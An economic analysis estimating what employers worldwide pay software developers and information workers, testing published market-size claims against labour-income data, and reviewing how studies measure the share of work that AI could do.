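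Calculating the wage bill requires the number of people paid to develop software in full-time equivalents, where two people who each work half the week count as one. JetBrains' figure of 20.8 million comes closest, although it counts people rather than full-time equivalents. Converting it should make little difference, because most American developers and testers work full time. If a tenth of the world's developers worked half-time, the total would fall by 5%, to 19.8 million.

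The choice of occupations matters more. In the American employer survey, 21% of workers in the occupations on JetBrains' list are database staff, statisticians, operations research analysts or data scientists. If the share is similar elsewhere, removing them leaves about 16.5 million developers and testers. Evans Data's 27 million may also be a count of professionals, and nothing the company has published rules that out. A reasonable range is therefore about 16 million to 27 million, with 20 million as the best single figure. Using 48.4 million and assuming everyone earns a professional's salary would make the estimated wage bill about 2.4 times too large.

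## What the world's software developers are paid

Adding up pay and benefits region by region gives a total of about $1.1 trillion for the world's software developers in 2025 at market exchange rates, roughly a third of it in the United States. Only the American part uses official data on what developers earn, so the true total could be from about $0.8 trillion to $1.9 trillion. Employers pay far less than the best-known total, the $3 trillion a year that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in October 2025.

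### The $3 trillion estimate

*The Trillion Dollar AI Software Development Stack* (Appenzeller and Li, 2025) multiplies 30 million developers by $100,000 each to get $3 trillion. The 30 million comes from a range between Evans Data's 27 million and SlashData's 47 million. The $100,000 is the "economic value" Appenzeller and Li assume a developer generates in a year, which they thought might be low for the United States and slightly high for the world.

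Pay seems to have guided the choice of number, even though value isn't the same as pay. Andreessen Horowitz also discussed the estimate on a podcast, which it republished in December 2025 as *The $3 Trillion AI Coding Opportunity*. In a transcript on StationLM, the speaker says $100,000 may be low for Americans because many of them "get paid a lot more".

Appenzeller and Li estimate that a simple coding assistant makes a developer about 20% more productive, and that the best deployments at least double productivity. They write that the doubling would add $3 trillion a year to GDP, about the size of the French economy. They base the 20% on dozens of conversations with enterprises and software companies over 12 months, and the doubling only on "anecdotal evidence". They don't explain how the companies measured productivity, and they cite no controlled trials.

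Even if some companies have doubled their productivity, the gain would reach $3 trillion only if every developer in the world worked in a deployment as good as the best ones, and if the second $3 trillion of software were as valuable as the first. The second would probably be worth less, because companies tend to build the software they need most first.

The gain is also larger than the amount employers could save by producing the same software with less labour. On Appenzeller and Li's figures, they would need half the labour, which would save $1.5 trillion if the $100,000 were pay. With a 20% gain, they would still need 83% of the labour (1 ÷ 1.2), so they would save $0.5 trillion rather than $0.6 trillion. Neither saving subtracts the cost of the AI.

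Appenzeller and Li put the cost of heavy use of a leading 2025 model at $2.50 a query. At three queries an hour, seven hours a day and 200 days a year, that comes to about $10,000 a year per developer, which they say is more than a junior developer costs in many regions. If so, $100,000 is probably much more than "slightly high" as a measure of pay worldwide, even allowing for the higher salaries of senior staff.

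Andreessen Horowitz invests in software startups, and the article ends by inviting founders to work with it, so the firm benefits if the market looks large. But Appenzeller and Li dismissed the idea that AI would replace software developers in the foreseeable future, and expected demand for software to grow.

### Developer pay in the United States

The United States has the best data. In May 2025, employers there had 2,150,380 people in the five occupations of the software group, paid a mean wage of $139,850 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Multiplying the two gives a wage bill of $301 billion before benefits. Software developers account for most of that bill, with 1,687,890 jobs at a mean wage of $148,100.

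Employers also pay for benefits. In March 2026, an hour of work by professional staff in private industry cost employers $72.99, including $50.53 in wages and $6.76 in paid leave, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The employer survey's annual wage already includes paid leave, because it is the hourly wage multiplied by 2,080 hours, or 52 weeks of 40 hours. Total cost is therefore 1.27 times the annual wage, which is $72.99 divided by the $57.29 spent on wages and paid leave. Dividing by wages alone would give 1.44, but would count paid leave twice.

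At that rate, the average developer costs an employer about $178,000 a year and the whole group costs $383 billion. Using 1.44 instead would count paid leave twice and add $51 billion.

Professional staff include nurses and others who earn less than developers, so their benefits may differ from developers' benefits. Private-sector workers around the 90th wage percentile are a closer match, since they earn about as much per hour as developers. Their multiplier is 1.31, which would raise the American total to $394 billion.

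### The European Union

*IT sector in focus*, a report for the EU agency Eurofound (Hurley, Sostero and colleagues, 2026), counts the people in the EU's ten largest computing occupations in 2024. There were 1,699,000 software developers, 609,000 application programmers and 404,000 people in the residual software category, which includes testers. These three groups total 2.71 million. Web developers are not among the ten largest occupations, so there were fewer than 377,000 of them.

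This total excludes 1,295,000 systems analysts so that it matches the American software group. Including them would raise the EU count by 48%, twice as much as the same change would raise the American count. Some of Europe's systems analysts probably do work that American employers would classify as software development.

Cyprus Mail's *ICT specialist employment in Cyprus dips, gender gap persists* (2026) reports Eurostat's count of 10.45 million information and communications technology (ICT) specialists in the EU in 2025. That count includes support technicians, electronic engineers and graphic designers, so using it as the number of developers would make the estimated EU wage bill for developers almost four times too large.

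The starting point for pay is the average cost of an hour of work across the EU economy. This was €34.9 in 2025, including 24.8% in non-wage costs such as employers' social contributions, according to *Bulgaria has lowest labour costs in EU in 2025*, a report of Eurostat data by the news agency BTA. According to Eurostat's *Hourly labour costs* (2025), the measure excludes farming and public administration. It includes training costs and payroll taxes, but compensation of employees makes up about 99% of it.

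Developers earn more than the average worker, but how much more has to be an assumption here. In the United States, the software group earns twice the average for all employees. Pay differences between occupations tend to be smaller in Europe, so the calculation below assumes that developers cost 1.4 times the average and work 1,600 hours a year:

1. €34.9 × 1.4 = €48.86 an hour.
2. €48.86 × 1,600 hours = about €78,200 a year.
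3. €78,200 × 1.13, roughly the average number of dollars to the euro in 2025 = about $88,300.
4. $88,300 minus 24.8% in non-wage costs = about $66,400 in pay.
5. $88,300 × 2.71 million developers = about $240 billion.

If European developers cost twice the average, as American ones do, the total would be $342 billion. The total also depends on where in the EU the developers are, because an hour of work cost €12 in Bulgaria and €56.8 in Luxembourg.

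### China, India and the rest of the world

China had 3.9 million developers in 2024, according to JetBrains. The number had been growing by about 5% a year, which suggests 4.1 million in 2025. JetBrains' figure for India in 2025 is 2.85 million. These counts include data scientists, so they are slightly broader than the American and European ones.

The pay figures for both countries are assumptions. For China, the assumed pay is $25,000 a year before bonuses. *AlphaEval* multiplies Chinese pay by 1.45 to cover contributions and yearly bonuses, which brings the employer's cost to $36,250. China's average labour income is roughly $14,000 per worker, if the country has a sixth of world output, the usual labour share and about 730 million workers. A developer therefore costs about two and a half times the average. This gap is wider than in the United States, which seems reasonable because many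 Chinese workers are still in farming.

The estimate for India starts from an average salary of 1,000,000 rupees, or about $11,500 at the 2025 exchange rate. Adding 15% for employers' contributions brings the cost to $13,200. This average is consistent with Appenzeller and Li's remark that junior developers in many regions cost less than $10,000.

Subtracting these four groups from a world total of 20 million developers leaves 8.2 million. The remaining countries include Japan, which is the largest with 1.3 million in 2024, Brazil, which had 0.6 million, and Britain, Canada and South Korea. If 40% of these 8.2 million developers work in rich countries for an average of $55,000, and 60% work in poorer ones for $17,000, the overall average is about $32,000, or $40,000 with another 25% for benefits and contributions.

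| | Developers | Average pay | Average employer cost | Total pay | Total employer cost | Source of pay figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.15 million | $139,850 | $178,200 | $301 billion | $383 billion | Official survey of the occupations |
| European Union | 2.71 million | $66,400 | $88,300 | $180 billion | $240 billion | Official average for all workers, with an assumed premium |
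| China | 4.10 million | $25,000 | $36,250 | $103 billion | $149 billion | Assumption |
| India | 2.85 million | $11,500 | $13,200 | $33 billion | $38 billion | Assumption |
| Rest of the world | 8.20 million | $32,000 | $40,000 | $262 billion | $328 billion | Assumption |
| World | 20.0 million | $43,900 | $56,900 | $879 billion | $1,138 billion | |

The United States has 11% of the developers in this table and 34% of the employer cost. Counting all the occupations on JetBrains' list, which include data scientists and database staff, would raise the American cost to about $449 billion and the American share of the cost to 38%. Using the household survey's count of 2.84 million people, at the same average cost, would raise them to $506 billion and 41%. Both shares assume that the world total stays at 20 million developers.

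The three rows with assumed pay make up 45% of the total. The world total would be about $1.4 trillion if pay in all three were 50% higher, and just under $1 trillion if it were a third lower.

### Averages and survey samples

Published salary figures are often medians, but total wages equal the mean salary multiplied by the number of workers. The median American software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 8% less than the mean. Using the median for American developers would underestimate their total wages by about $20 billion.

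The difference is much larger worldwide, because a small number of developers in rich countries earn several times as much as most others. Under the table's assumptions, and ignoring pay differences within each group, the median developer is in China and earns $25,000. Multiplying that by 20 million developers gives $0.5 trillion, but total pay is almost $0.9 trillion.

International surveys tend to overstate pay because people in rich countries are more likely to take part. In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey of 65,000 developers, full-stack developers, who work on both the user interface and the server side of software, had a median salary of $63,333, according to ITP's *Global developer rates have taken a hit*. This is well above the estimated world mean of $43,900, even though median pay is normally lower than mean pay.

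The sample probably explains much of this. ITP, a New Zealand association of IT professionals, reports that 396 respondents, or 0.7%, were from New Zealand. If 0.7% of the world's 20 million developers lived there, the country would have 140,000 developers, more than 2.5% of its population. By comparison, the American software group is about 0.6% of the US population.

A modest skew in where respondents live can change a survey's average pay a lot. If Americans made up 20% of respondents instead of 11%, the average in the table would rise from $43,900 to $53,900. A change in the mix of respondents can also look like a change in pay. The Stack Overflow median fell by 11% between 2023 and 2024, and some of that fall could have come from a larger share of respondents living in poorer countries.

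JetBrains reduces the problem in its own survey by weighting responses by region, but this can't correct for who responds within a country. If Indian developers who work for foreign companies are more likely to answer, the survey will overstate Indian pay. The company's salary calculator shows pay by country instead of a single world figure, and covers only fully employed people with coding experience. It includes bonuses, some of which the official American wage leaves out.

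### Stock, contractors and outsourcing

Large American technology companies pay many developers partly in stock, which counts as labour compensation. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't mention stock in its definition of wages or its list of benefits, so the American total probably leaves out most of it. If a fifth of American developers received an average of $100,000 a year in stock, that would add $43 billion, raising the American total by 11% and the world total by about 4%. The world total would still be far below $3 trillion.

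The American employer survey also leaves out the self-employed. According to ITP, 18% of developers in the Stack Overflow survey were independent contractors or self-employed in 2024, up from 9.5% in 2020. Official American projections imply a far lower share. They include roughly 30,000 more software developers than the employer survey, which would add only around $5 billion at the average employer cost. Some people who call themselves contractors may be employed by a staffing agency, in which case the employer survey already counts them.

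Self-employment matters more in Europe, where Hurley and colleagues found that 21.7% of application programmers worked full time for themselves. The EU count includes them, and the table uses the same cost for them as for employees.

Outsourcing creates a different gap, between what developers cost their employer and what the customer pays. Suppose an Indian developer costs her employer $13,200 a year, and the employer charges an American client $40,000 for her work. The wage bill includes only the $13,200, but the client would avoid paying $40,000 if AI did the job, so a wage bill can understate what customers might save. This gap is becoming more important in Europe, where the share of ICT specialists working for computing service companies rose from 29.0% in 2011 to 38.4% in 2024.

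### Exchange rates

At the 2021 PPP rate, the assumed Indian salary is worth about $48,000 instead of $11,500, and India's total rises from $38 billion to about $158 billion. Savings in actual dollars would still have to be calculated from the $38 billion total.

At the average 2024 market rate of about $1.08 to the euro, the EU total would be $229 billion instead of $240 billion.

### Which totals are defensible

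The choice of developer count and average pay can change the result more than sevenfold:

| Number of developers | At $40,000 each | At $60,000 each | At $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million (low end of the professional range) | $0.6 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| 20.8 million (JetBrains) | $0.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| 27 million (Evans Data) | $1.1 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
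| 30 million (Appenzeller and Li) | $1.2 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $3.0 trillion |
| 48.4 million (SlashData) | $1.9 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $4.8 trillion |

For 16 million to 27 million professional developers, a reasonable average is $40,000 in pay, or $60,000 in full cost to employers. That gives a total of $0.6–1.1 trillion in pay, or $1.0–1.6 trillion in employer cost. If the count and the assumed salaries outside the United States and the EU are both too high or both too low, employer cost could be anywhere from about $0.8 trillion to $1.9 trillion.

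An average of $100,000 per developer is too high for any of these counts if it means pay or employer cost. At that average, 30 million developers would cost $3 trillion. American developers account for $383 billion, so the other 27.85 million would have to average $94,000, which is more than the estimate for the EU and about seven times the estimate for India.

An average of $100,000 for SlashData's 48.4 million developers would be even less plausible, because they would receive almost 8% of the world's $62 trillion in labour income while making up 1.3% of its workers. At $40,000 each, the total would be $1.9 trillion, which is barely within the plausible range, but only because it includes salaries for students and hobbyists.

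The figure of $100,000 per professional developer is more reasonable as a measure of value. Employers' costs average $56,900 per developer. If that is 52.6% of the value a developer produces, matching labour's share of world output, the value is about $108,000. But at $100,000 each, 20 million professionals would still produce $2 trillion, not $3 trillion.

Appenzeller and Li's productivity claims also imply smaller savings when applied to the $1.1 trillion that employers pay. If output stayed the same, making every developer 20% more productive would save about $190 billion a year, and doubling their productivity would save about $570 billion, before subtracting the cost of the AI.

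## Information workers: who they are and what they are paid

About 900 million people worldwide work as managers, professionals, technicians or clerks. Together they receive roughly $32 trillion a year, about half of the world's labour income. This estimate is for 2025, at market exchange rates, and includes benefits, employers' contributions and what the self-employed earn from their work. The plausible range is $25–35 trillion. Published totals for information workers run from $15 trillion to $70 trillion, so several are far too low or too high.

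### Where the category came from

The economist Fritz Machlup made the first broad measurement of the knowledge economy in 1962. He defined knowledge as "anything that is known by somebody", according to *The Knowledge Economy* (Godin, 2008). He counted spreading knowledge as well as producing it, so he included secretaries and television stations alongside researchers. He estimated that these activities made up 29% of American gross national product (GNP, a measure similar to GDP) in 1958.

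That percentage measures output rather than pay. It included the production of stationery and typewriters, according to Notebooks' *Fritz Machlup, the "Knowledge Industry," and Alvin Toffler* (1996), so it counted manual work such as that of a machinist who made typewriters.

The management writer Peter Drucker introduced the term "knowledge worker" three years before Machlup's book. It usually means people whose main asset is their expertise, such as engineers, doctors and lawyers. A typist handles information all day but isn't a knowledge worker in that sense, so a strict count of knowledge workers is much lower than a count of information workers.

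Porat's *The Information Economy* (1977), a study for the US Department of Commerce, looked at occupations as well as industries, so it covered both firms that sell information and the information work that other firms do for themselves, such as a steelmaker's bookkeeping. Godin's history of the concept, also titled *The Information Economy* (2008), reports Porat's findings that information workers grew from less than 10% of the American workforce in 1860 to over 40% in 1970, and that they received 53% of labour income in 1967. The two later figures imply that the average information worker earned about 1.7 times the average for other workers.

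*Service Industrialization, Employment and Wages in the US Information Economy* (Nath, Apte and Karmarkar, 2020) gives more recent American figures. In 2017, information workers held 45.8% of jobs and received 56.9% of wages. They earned $62,884 on average, 1.56 times the $40,254 that other workers earned, up from 1.44 times in 1999. Information workers' share of jobs fell by two percentage points between 2007 and 2017 while their share of wages held steady, because clerical and sales jobs declined and better-paid management and computing jobs grew.

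Even within one country, estimates of the number of information workers vary widely between researchers. Nath and colleagues put information workers at 47.8% of American jobs in 2002, but they also cite a study by the economist Edward Wolff that found 59% in 2000. The labour market didn't change that much in two years, so most of the gap, roughly 15 million jobs, must come from classifying the same occupations differently.

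### A definition that works across countries

The ILO's list of occupations, ISCO-08, is the practical choice for a world total because many countries report employment by its ten major groups. Information workers can reasonably be defined as the first four groups: managers, professionals, technicians and associate professionals, and clerical support workers. According to the World Health Organization's copy of the list, managers "plan, direct, coordinate and evaluate" the activities of organisations, and professionals "increase the existing stock of knowledge", apply it or teach it.

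The ILO estimates that managers, professionals and technicians made up 20.1% of the world's workers in 2023, up from 18.9% in 2013. All of that growth came from professionals, whose share rose from 8.7% to 10.4%, while the combined share of managers and technicians fell from 10.2% to 9.7%.

Clerks are harder to count, because the ILO's summary puts them in a medium-skill group with shop staff, builders, drivers and factory workers. That group makes up 39.7% of the world's workers. The ILO also found that 12.3% of the group have jobs highly exposed to generative AI, such as general office clerks and contact centre salespersons. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4.9% of the world's workers. This suggests that 5% is about right for clerks, although the figure includes some salespeople and leaves out clerks with less exposed jobs.

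| ISCO-08 major group | Share of the world's workers | Number in 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals (2) | 10.4% | 370 million | ILO estimate for 2023 |
| Managers and technicians (1 and 3) | 9.7% | 350 million | ILO estimate for 2023 |
| Clerks (4) | About 5% | 190 million | Inferred from ILO exposure figures |
| Total | About 25% | 910 million | |

The table applies 2023 shares to 3.6 billion workers in 2025. If the first three groups kept growing at the same pace, the table undercounts them by only about 9 million.

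Including clerks also means that the total doesn't depend on whether a country classifies someone as a clerk or a technician. In Japan, managers, professionals and technicians made up only 21% of workers in 2024, according to *Employment by occupation and sex* (2026) by JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute. The average for high-income countries is 44.3%. But another 21% of Japanese workers were clerks, an unusually high share. JILPT had to fit Japan's job categories into the international ones, and some people whom other countries call technicians were probably counted as clerks.

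### A nurse, a teacher, a shop manager and a call-centre agent

This definition counts nurses and teachers as information workers. In the World Bank copy of the classification, nurses can be in group 22 (health professionals) or group 32 (health associate professionals), and teachers are in group 23. The total includes their whole salaries, although a nurse may spend an hour of a shift on notes and the rest with patients, and some teachers spend much of the day supervising six-year-olds.

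A supermarket manager is in group 14, with other retail and hospitality managers. A corner shop owner who mostly serves customers would normally be in group 52, sales workers, and so would not count as an information worker, even though the owner also does the ordering and accounts.

The rule counts a call-centre agent who answers questions about bills as an information worker, because she is a customer service clerk (group 42), but it excludes an agent who sells phone contracts, because she is a sales worker. Excluding sales jobs like this one makes little sense for an estimate of what AI could do, since the work consists entirely of talking and typing. The rule also includes many hours of physical work in other jobs.

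This is tolerable as long as the estimate of how much work AI can do covers the same group of workers. If someone measures the share of insurance office work that AI can do and multiplies it by a wage bill that includes nurses and teachers, the answer will be too high.

### The published totals

The lowest of the recent totals is $15 trillion, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. In *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) argue that AI agents put this "information work economy" at risk. They count more than 1 billion information workers, which they call roughly a third of the ILO's 3.6 billion workers, but they give no source for the $15 trillion.

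Their headcount of one billion is a little high but not unreasonable, since it is 10% above the estimate in the table. A full third of the world's workers would be 1.2 billion people, which would require 13% of all workers to be clerks.

*The $6 Trillion AI Teammate Economy is Here* (2025), by the venture capital firm Mayfield, gives a figure twice as high, describing the global white-collar workforce as a $30 trillion market. The $6 trillion in the title is 20% of that, the share of roles Mayfield believes AI "teammates" can capture by 2030. Mayfield says 60% of American jobs, or 90–100 million, are white-collar, and that this translates to $30 trillion globally at $105,000–135,000 per employee, but it doesn't explain how it gets from the American jobs to the global figure. At that cost per employee, $30 trillion would pay for only 220–285 million people, about a quarter to a third of the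 world's information workers.

Several commentators give higher totals. Robonomics' *Coding*, a newsletter post about the market for coding agents, multiplies more than 1 billion knowledge workers by $35,000–50,000 to get $35–50 trillion, with the caveat that not all of it is addressable. *The Job-Centric AI Revolution* (Houston, 2024) gives $52 trillion in salaries at around $50,000 per worker, which implies about 1.04 billion workers. Houston then divides the total by 1,000 job roles and tells founders that the average role is a $52 billion market.

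The highest figure, $50–70 trillion, is in Smithery's *Knowledge Worker Global Salaries Data Skill*, a reference file written for AI agents. It assumes more than 1 billion workers at $50,000–70,000 each. It also puts the number of American knowledge workers at 100 million, or 38–42% of the country's workforce, which implies a total workforce of about 240–260 million. That is too high. Mayfield's figures imply 150–167 million jobs, which is much closer to the actual number.

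### Two tests

The first test is to divide each total by its number of workers and compare the result with pay worldwide. The second is to subtract the total from the world's labour income, $62 trillion in 2025, and see how much is left for everyone else.

| Source | Total | Workers | Average per information worker | Average left for each other worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Laughlin and colleagues | $15 trillion | Over 1 billion | $15,000 | $18,100 |
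| Mayfield | $30 trillion | Not stated (910 million assumed) | $33,000 | $11,900 |
| Robonomics, low | $35 trillion | Over 1 billion | $35,000 | $10,400 |
| Robonomics, high | $50 trillion | Over 1 billion | $50,000 | $4,600 |
| Houston | $52 trillion | 1.04 billion | $50,000 | $3,900 |
| Smithery, high | $70 trillion | Over 1 billion | $70,000 | Less than nothing |

The $15 trillion total is too low for a billion information workers. It works out to $15,000 each, less than the average of about $17,000 for all the world's workers, who include farmhands, cleaners and drivers. The article's figure for a typical American knowledge worker, $350–500 a day, also suggests the total is too low. At that rate, 90 million Americans working 250 days a year would cost $8–11 trillion, more than half of the world total.

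O'Laughlin and colleagues may have meant a narrower group. They describe information work as reading unstructured material, applying expertise, writing structured output and checking it, which fits a financial analyst much better than a nurse. Or the number may not measure pay. Robonomics gives almost the same figure, $15–16 trillion, for the "broader digital economy", which it keeps separate from the cost of labour.

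Houston's $52 trillion, by contrast, is too high. It would leave $10 trillion for the other 2.6 billion workers, so the average information worker would earn about 13 times as much as the average other worker. Measured against world labour income in 2024, the year he was writing, it would leave only $7 trillion. Builders, drivers, shop staff and other non-information workers in rich countries alone earn about $13 trillion on the estimate below, more than either amount. Smithery's upper figure is more than everyone in the world earns from work.

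These high totals all seem to come from applying rich-country pay to a worldwide headcount. An average of $50,000 is close to the average labour income in rich countries, roughly $51,000, but more than half of the world's information workers live elsewhere, including Indian schoolteachers, Nigerian bank clerks and Chinese accountants. Smithery's lower total, $50 trillion, includes $10–11 trillion for the United States, so the 900 million workers in other countries would have to average about $44,000. That is more than the estimated $36,250 it costs to employ a software developer in China.

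Multiplying Mayfield's cost per employee, $105,000–135,000, by all 910 million information workers would give $96–123 trillion, which shows how large this error can get. Mayfield's own figure of $30 trillion passes both tests, but a reader can't tell whether the firm reached it by sound reasoning.

The estimates differ much less for the United States. Mayfield's inputs give $9.5–13.5 trillion, and Smithery's figure is $10–11 trillion. If American labour income is about $17 trillion, the 56.9% share that Nath and colleagues found would be $9.7 trillion. Nearly all of the disagreement is about pay in the rest of the world, for which the commentators cite no data.

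### Building a total from employment and pay

No agency publishes the world wage bill for information workers, but it can be estimated from the top down by dividing the known total of labour income between information workers and everyone else. One advantage is that the estimate can't exceed what the world's workers earn.

1. **Split the world's workers into rich countries and the rest.** The ILO's figures imply that managers, professionals and technicians are about 16% of workers in upper-middle-income countries and 13.5% in lower-middle-income ones. Low-income countries probably have a smaller share, so 14% is a fair average outside the rich countries. The world average can only be 20.1% if rich countries, at 44.3%, have about a fifth of all workers. That gives 720 million workers in rich countries and 2.88 billion elsewhere.
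2. **Add clerks.** Assume that they are 10% of workers in rich countries and 4% elsewhere, which matches the world figure of about 5%. Information workers are then 54% of the workforce in rich countries, or 390 million people, and 18% elsewhere, or 520 million.
3. **Split the world's pay.** Workers in advanced economies receive about $37 trillion of the $62 trillion, and everyone else receives $25 trillion.
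4. **Choose a pay ratio.** For rich countries, use the American ratio of 1.56 between information workers and others. For the rest of the world, assume a ratio of 2, since most of the other workers there are farmers, labourers and small traders.
5. **Calculate information workers' share of pay.** If they are a share *s* of workers and earn *r* times as much as others, they receive *sr* ÷ (*sr* + 1 − *s*) of all pay. In rich countries that is 0.847 ÷ (0.847 + 0.457), or 65%. Elsewhere it is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.82), or about 31%.

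| | Information workers | Their average labour income | Other workers' average | Information workers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 390 million | $61,500 | $39,400 | $24.0 trillion |
| Rest of the world | 520 million | $14,700 | $7,400 | $7.6 trillion |
| World | 910 million | $34,800 | $11,300 | $31.7 trillion |

Worldwide, information workers earn about three times as much as other workers. This gap is wider than the gap within rich countries or within other countries, because 43% of information workers are in rich countries, compared with 20% of all workers.

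### How firm the estimate is

The least certain input is the pay ratio outside rich countries. A ratio of 2 is at least consistent with the earlier estimate that Chinese developers cost two and a half times the country's average, since teachers and clerks earn less than developers. But pay data for these countries are weak because much of the work is informal. A ratio of 1.5 would lower the world total by $1.4 trillion, and a ratio of 3 would raise it by $2.3 trillion.

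The ratio for rich countries is based only on American data, and on wages rather than full labour income. The American results from Porat's time to 2017 fall between 1.4 and 1.7. Results range from $29 trillion with the low ratios for both groups of countries to $35 trillion with the high ones.

The ILO's high-income group also covers more countries than the IMF's list of advanced economies, so its workers must earn somewhat more than $37 trillion. Moving $3 trillion of pay from the poorer group to the richer one would raise the total by about $1 trillion.

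The definition of an information worker affects the total more than any of these. If 45.8% of workers in rich countries handle information, as in the American study, rather than 54%, those countries' part of the total falls from $24 trillion to $21 trillion. Leaving out all clerks would remove nearly $4 trillion worldwide if they earn no more than non-information workers in the same countries. Leaving out health and teaching staff would remove about $6 trillion if they are a fifth of information workers and earn the group's average pay. An estimate of office work alone would therefore start from about $25 trillion.

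If benefits and employers' contributions are a fifth of the total, the full group of 910 million receives about $25 trillion in wages alone. This reduction is separate from the one for office work, and the two figures are similar only by coincidence. Applying both would give about $20 trillion.

At purchasing power parity (PPP), the same method gives about $49 trillion, or $54,000 per information worker. This total is close to those from Houston and Robonomics, so their averages would be reasonable in international dollars. But neither mentions PPP, and both use their totals to estimate the size of a market in which customers would pay at market exchange rates.

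The world's 20 million software developers are about 2% of all information workers, and the $1.1 trillion that employers spend on them is less than 4% of the $32 trillion spent on all information workers. Evidence about AI in software therefore comes from a small and unusually well-paid part of the group. If AI cut the cost of developers by a tenth, employers would save about $0.1 trillion a year. The same percentage cut across all information work would save $3.2 trillion, nearly three times what employers spend on developers.

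## What share of information work AI could do

Tasks that AI agents could do at least in part take up just over 70% of the work time in information jobs, but tasks they could finish without a person take up no more than about 10%. Both figures are based on task ratings in *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026). Published headline figures for AI's reach range from 2.5% of work to 93% of jobs, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each study counts.

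### How an exposure score is made

Researchers calculate exposure scores from a list of tasks. Most use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks 923 occupations into 18,796 task statements. People or AI models rate each task on a fixed scale. The researchers average the ratings for each occupation, then combine these scores, weighting them by number of workers, hours or wages.

The best-known scale comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. A task is exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Some tasks need only the model, while others would also need software that someone has yet to build around it. In their main measure, Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that needed extra software half credit. An invented payroll clerk shows how much the choice of credit matters:

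| Task | Share of her time | What would halve the time | No credit for extra software | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter hours from timesheets | 40% | AI plus extra software | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Calculate pay and deductions | 30% | AI plus extra software | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Answer staff questions by email | 20% | AI alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Collect signed forms in person | 10% | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
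| Total | 100% | | 20% | 55% | 90% |

Her job is 20%, 55% or 90% exposed, but these figures don't measure how much of it AI would take over. Even at 90% exposure, she would save 45% of her hours if AI exactly halved the time each exposed task takes.

The totals also depend on the weight given to each task. Weighting her four tasks equally would change the scores to 25%, 50% and 75%. Eloundou and colleagues gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplementary ones. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) instead estimates the time each task takes from surveys of how often workers do it.

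Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño created a scale for how much of a task can be delegated to AI agents, which can use software and work through many steps on their own. A task is partly delegable if an agent can carry out substantial steps of it but a person must do or correct the rest. It is fully delegable if the person only has to assign the task and accept the result. For payroll clerks, whose job has 21 tasks, they found that 100% of the work was at least partly delegable and 16% was fully delegable. They also estimated that agents could take over 74% of the working time. Any of these three figures could be reported as the share of payroll work that AI can do.

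### Jobs, hours and wages

Suppose a company has 100 staff in three occupations:

| Occupation | Staff | Hours a year each | Pay per hour | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 20 | 2,000 | $60 | 60% |
| Office clerks | 30 | 1,500 | $25 | 40% |
| Warehouse staff | 50 | 1,000 | $20 | 10% |

The company's average exposure is 29% when all jobs are weighted equally, 35% when they are weighted by hours worked, and 44% when they are weighted by pay. 20% of the staff have jobs that are more than half exposed, and 100% have jobs that are at least a tenth exposed. All five percentages come from the same ratings, but only the 44% is suitable for a calculation that starts from a wage bill.

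Real data show the same pattern. Mouchel and colleagues report that, on the 2023 ratings, average exposure is 50% for the best-paid fifth of American workers and 18% for the worst-paid fifth. Weighting by wages therefore raises average exposure in America.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that 48.7% of work was at least partly delegable in high-income countries and 22.5% in low-income ones. The world average, weighted by workers, was 35.2%. Workers in rich countries receive about 60% of the world's pay, so weighting the country groups by pay would raise the average to about 41%, even before allowing for pay differences within countries.

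### Estimates from task ratings

Eloundou and colleagues published the first influential estimate for language models in March 2023. They found that 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. Most of that exposure depended on software that didn't exist yet. A language model alone could speed up about 15% of tasks, or 47–56% with the extra software. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which sells such models.

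Mouchel and colleagues used the same 2023 ratings to recalculate how many Americans work in occupations that are more than half exposed. They got 5.5 million with no credit for unbuilt software, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. They argue that the right credit can't be determined from data, because it depends on what the index is for. But some of the missing software now exists, which settles part of the question.

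Seven newer AI models rated every task again, assuming an AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office programs. They put only 12–24% of tasks in the group where AI needs more software or image recognition, down from 41% in 2023. They moved some tasks to the group AI can speed up alone and others to the group it can't help with. In the version of the index adjusted to match observed AI use, exposure rose from 53% to 86% for paralegals and fell from 96% to 21% for court reporters.

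The ILO estimated in May 2025 that nearly one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. Of all workers, 16.3% have medium exposure and 7.5%, or about 270 million people, have high exposure, meaning AI could automate most of their tasks. The one-in-four figure counts everyone in an exposed occupation, even though they spend some of their hours on tasks AI can't do, so it isn't the share of the world's pay that AI could replace.

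*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) matched more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills of 151 million American workers. The tools could perform skills worth 11.7% of these workers' total wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year. The skills they could perform in technology occupations, where AI use is already visible, were worth 2.2% of the same total, or about $211 billion.

The dollar figures are less reliable than the percentages. Chopra and colleagues put total wages at just over $9.4 trillion, and 11.7% of that is $1.1 trillion. The $211 billion covers 1.9 million technology workers, or $111,000 each, which looks more like their whole salary than the part that pays for exposed skills. The $9.4 trillion also seems to exclude benefits, since American labour income is about $17 trillion.

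The index includes only tools that businesses already use, which lowers the 11.7% by leaving out whatever the newest models can do before someone turns them into products. But it also counts a tool that can perform a skill in one occupation as able to perform it in every other, which raises the figure.

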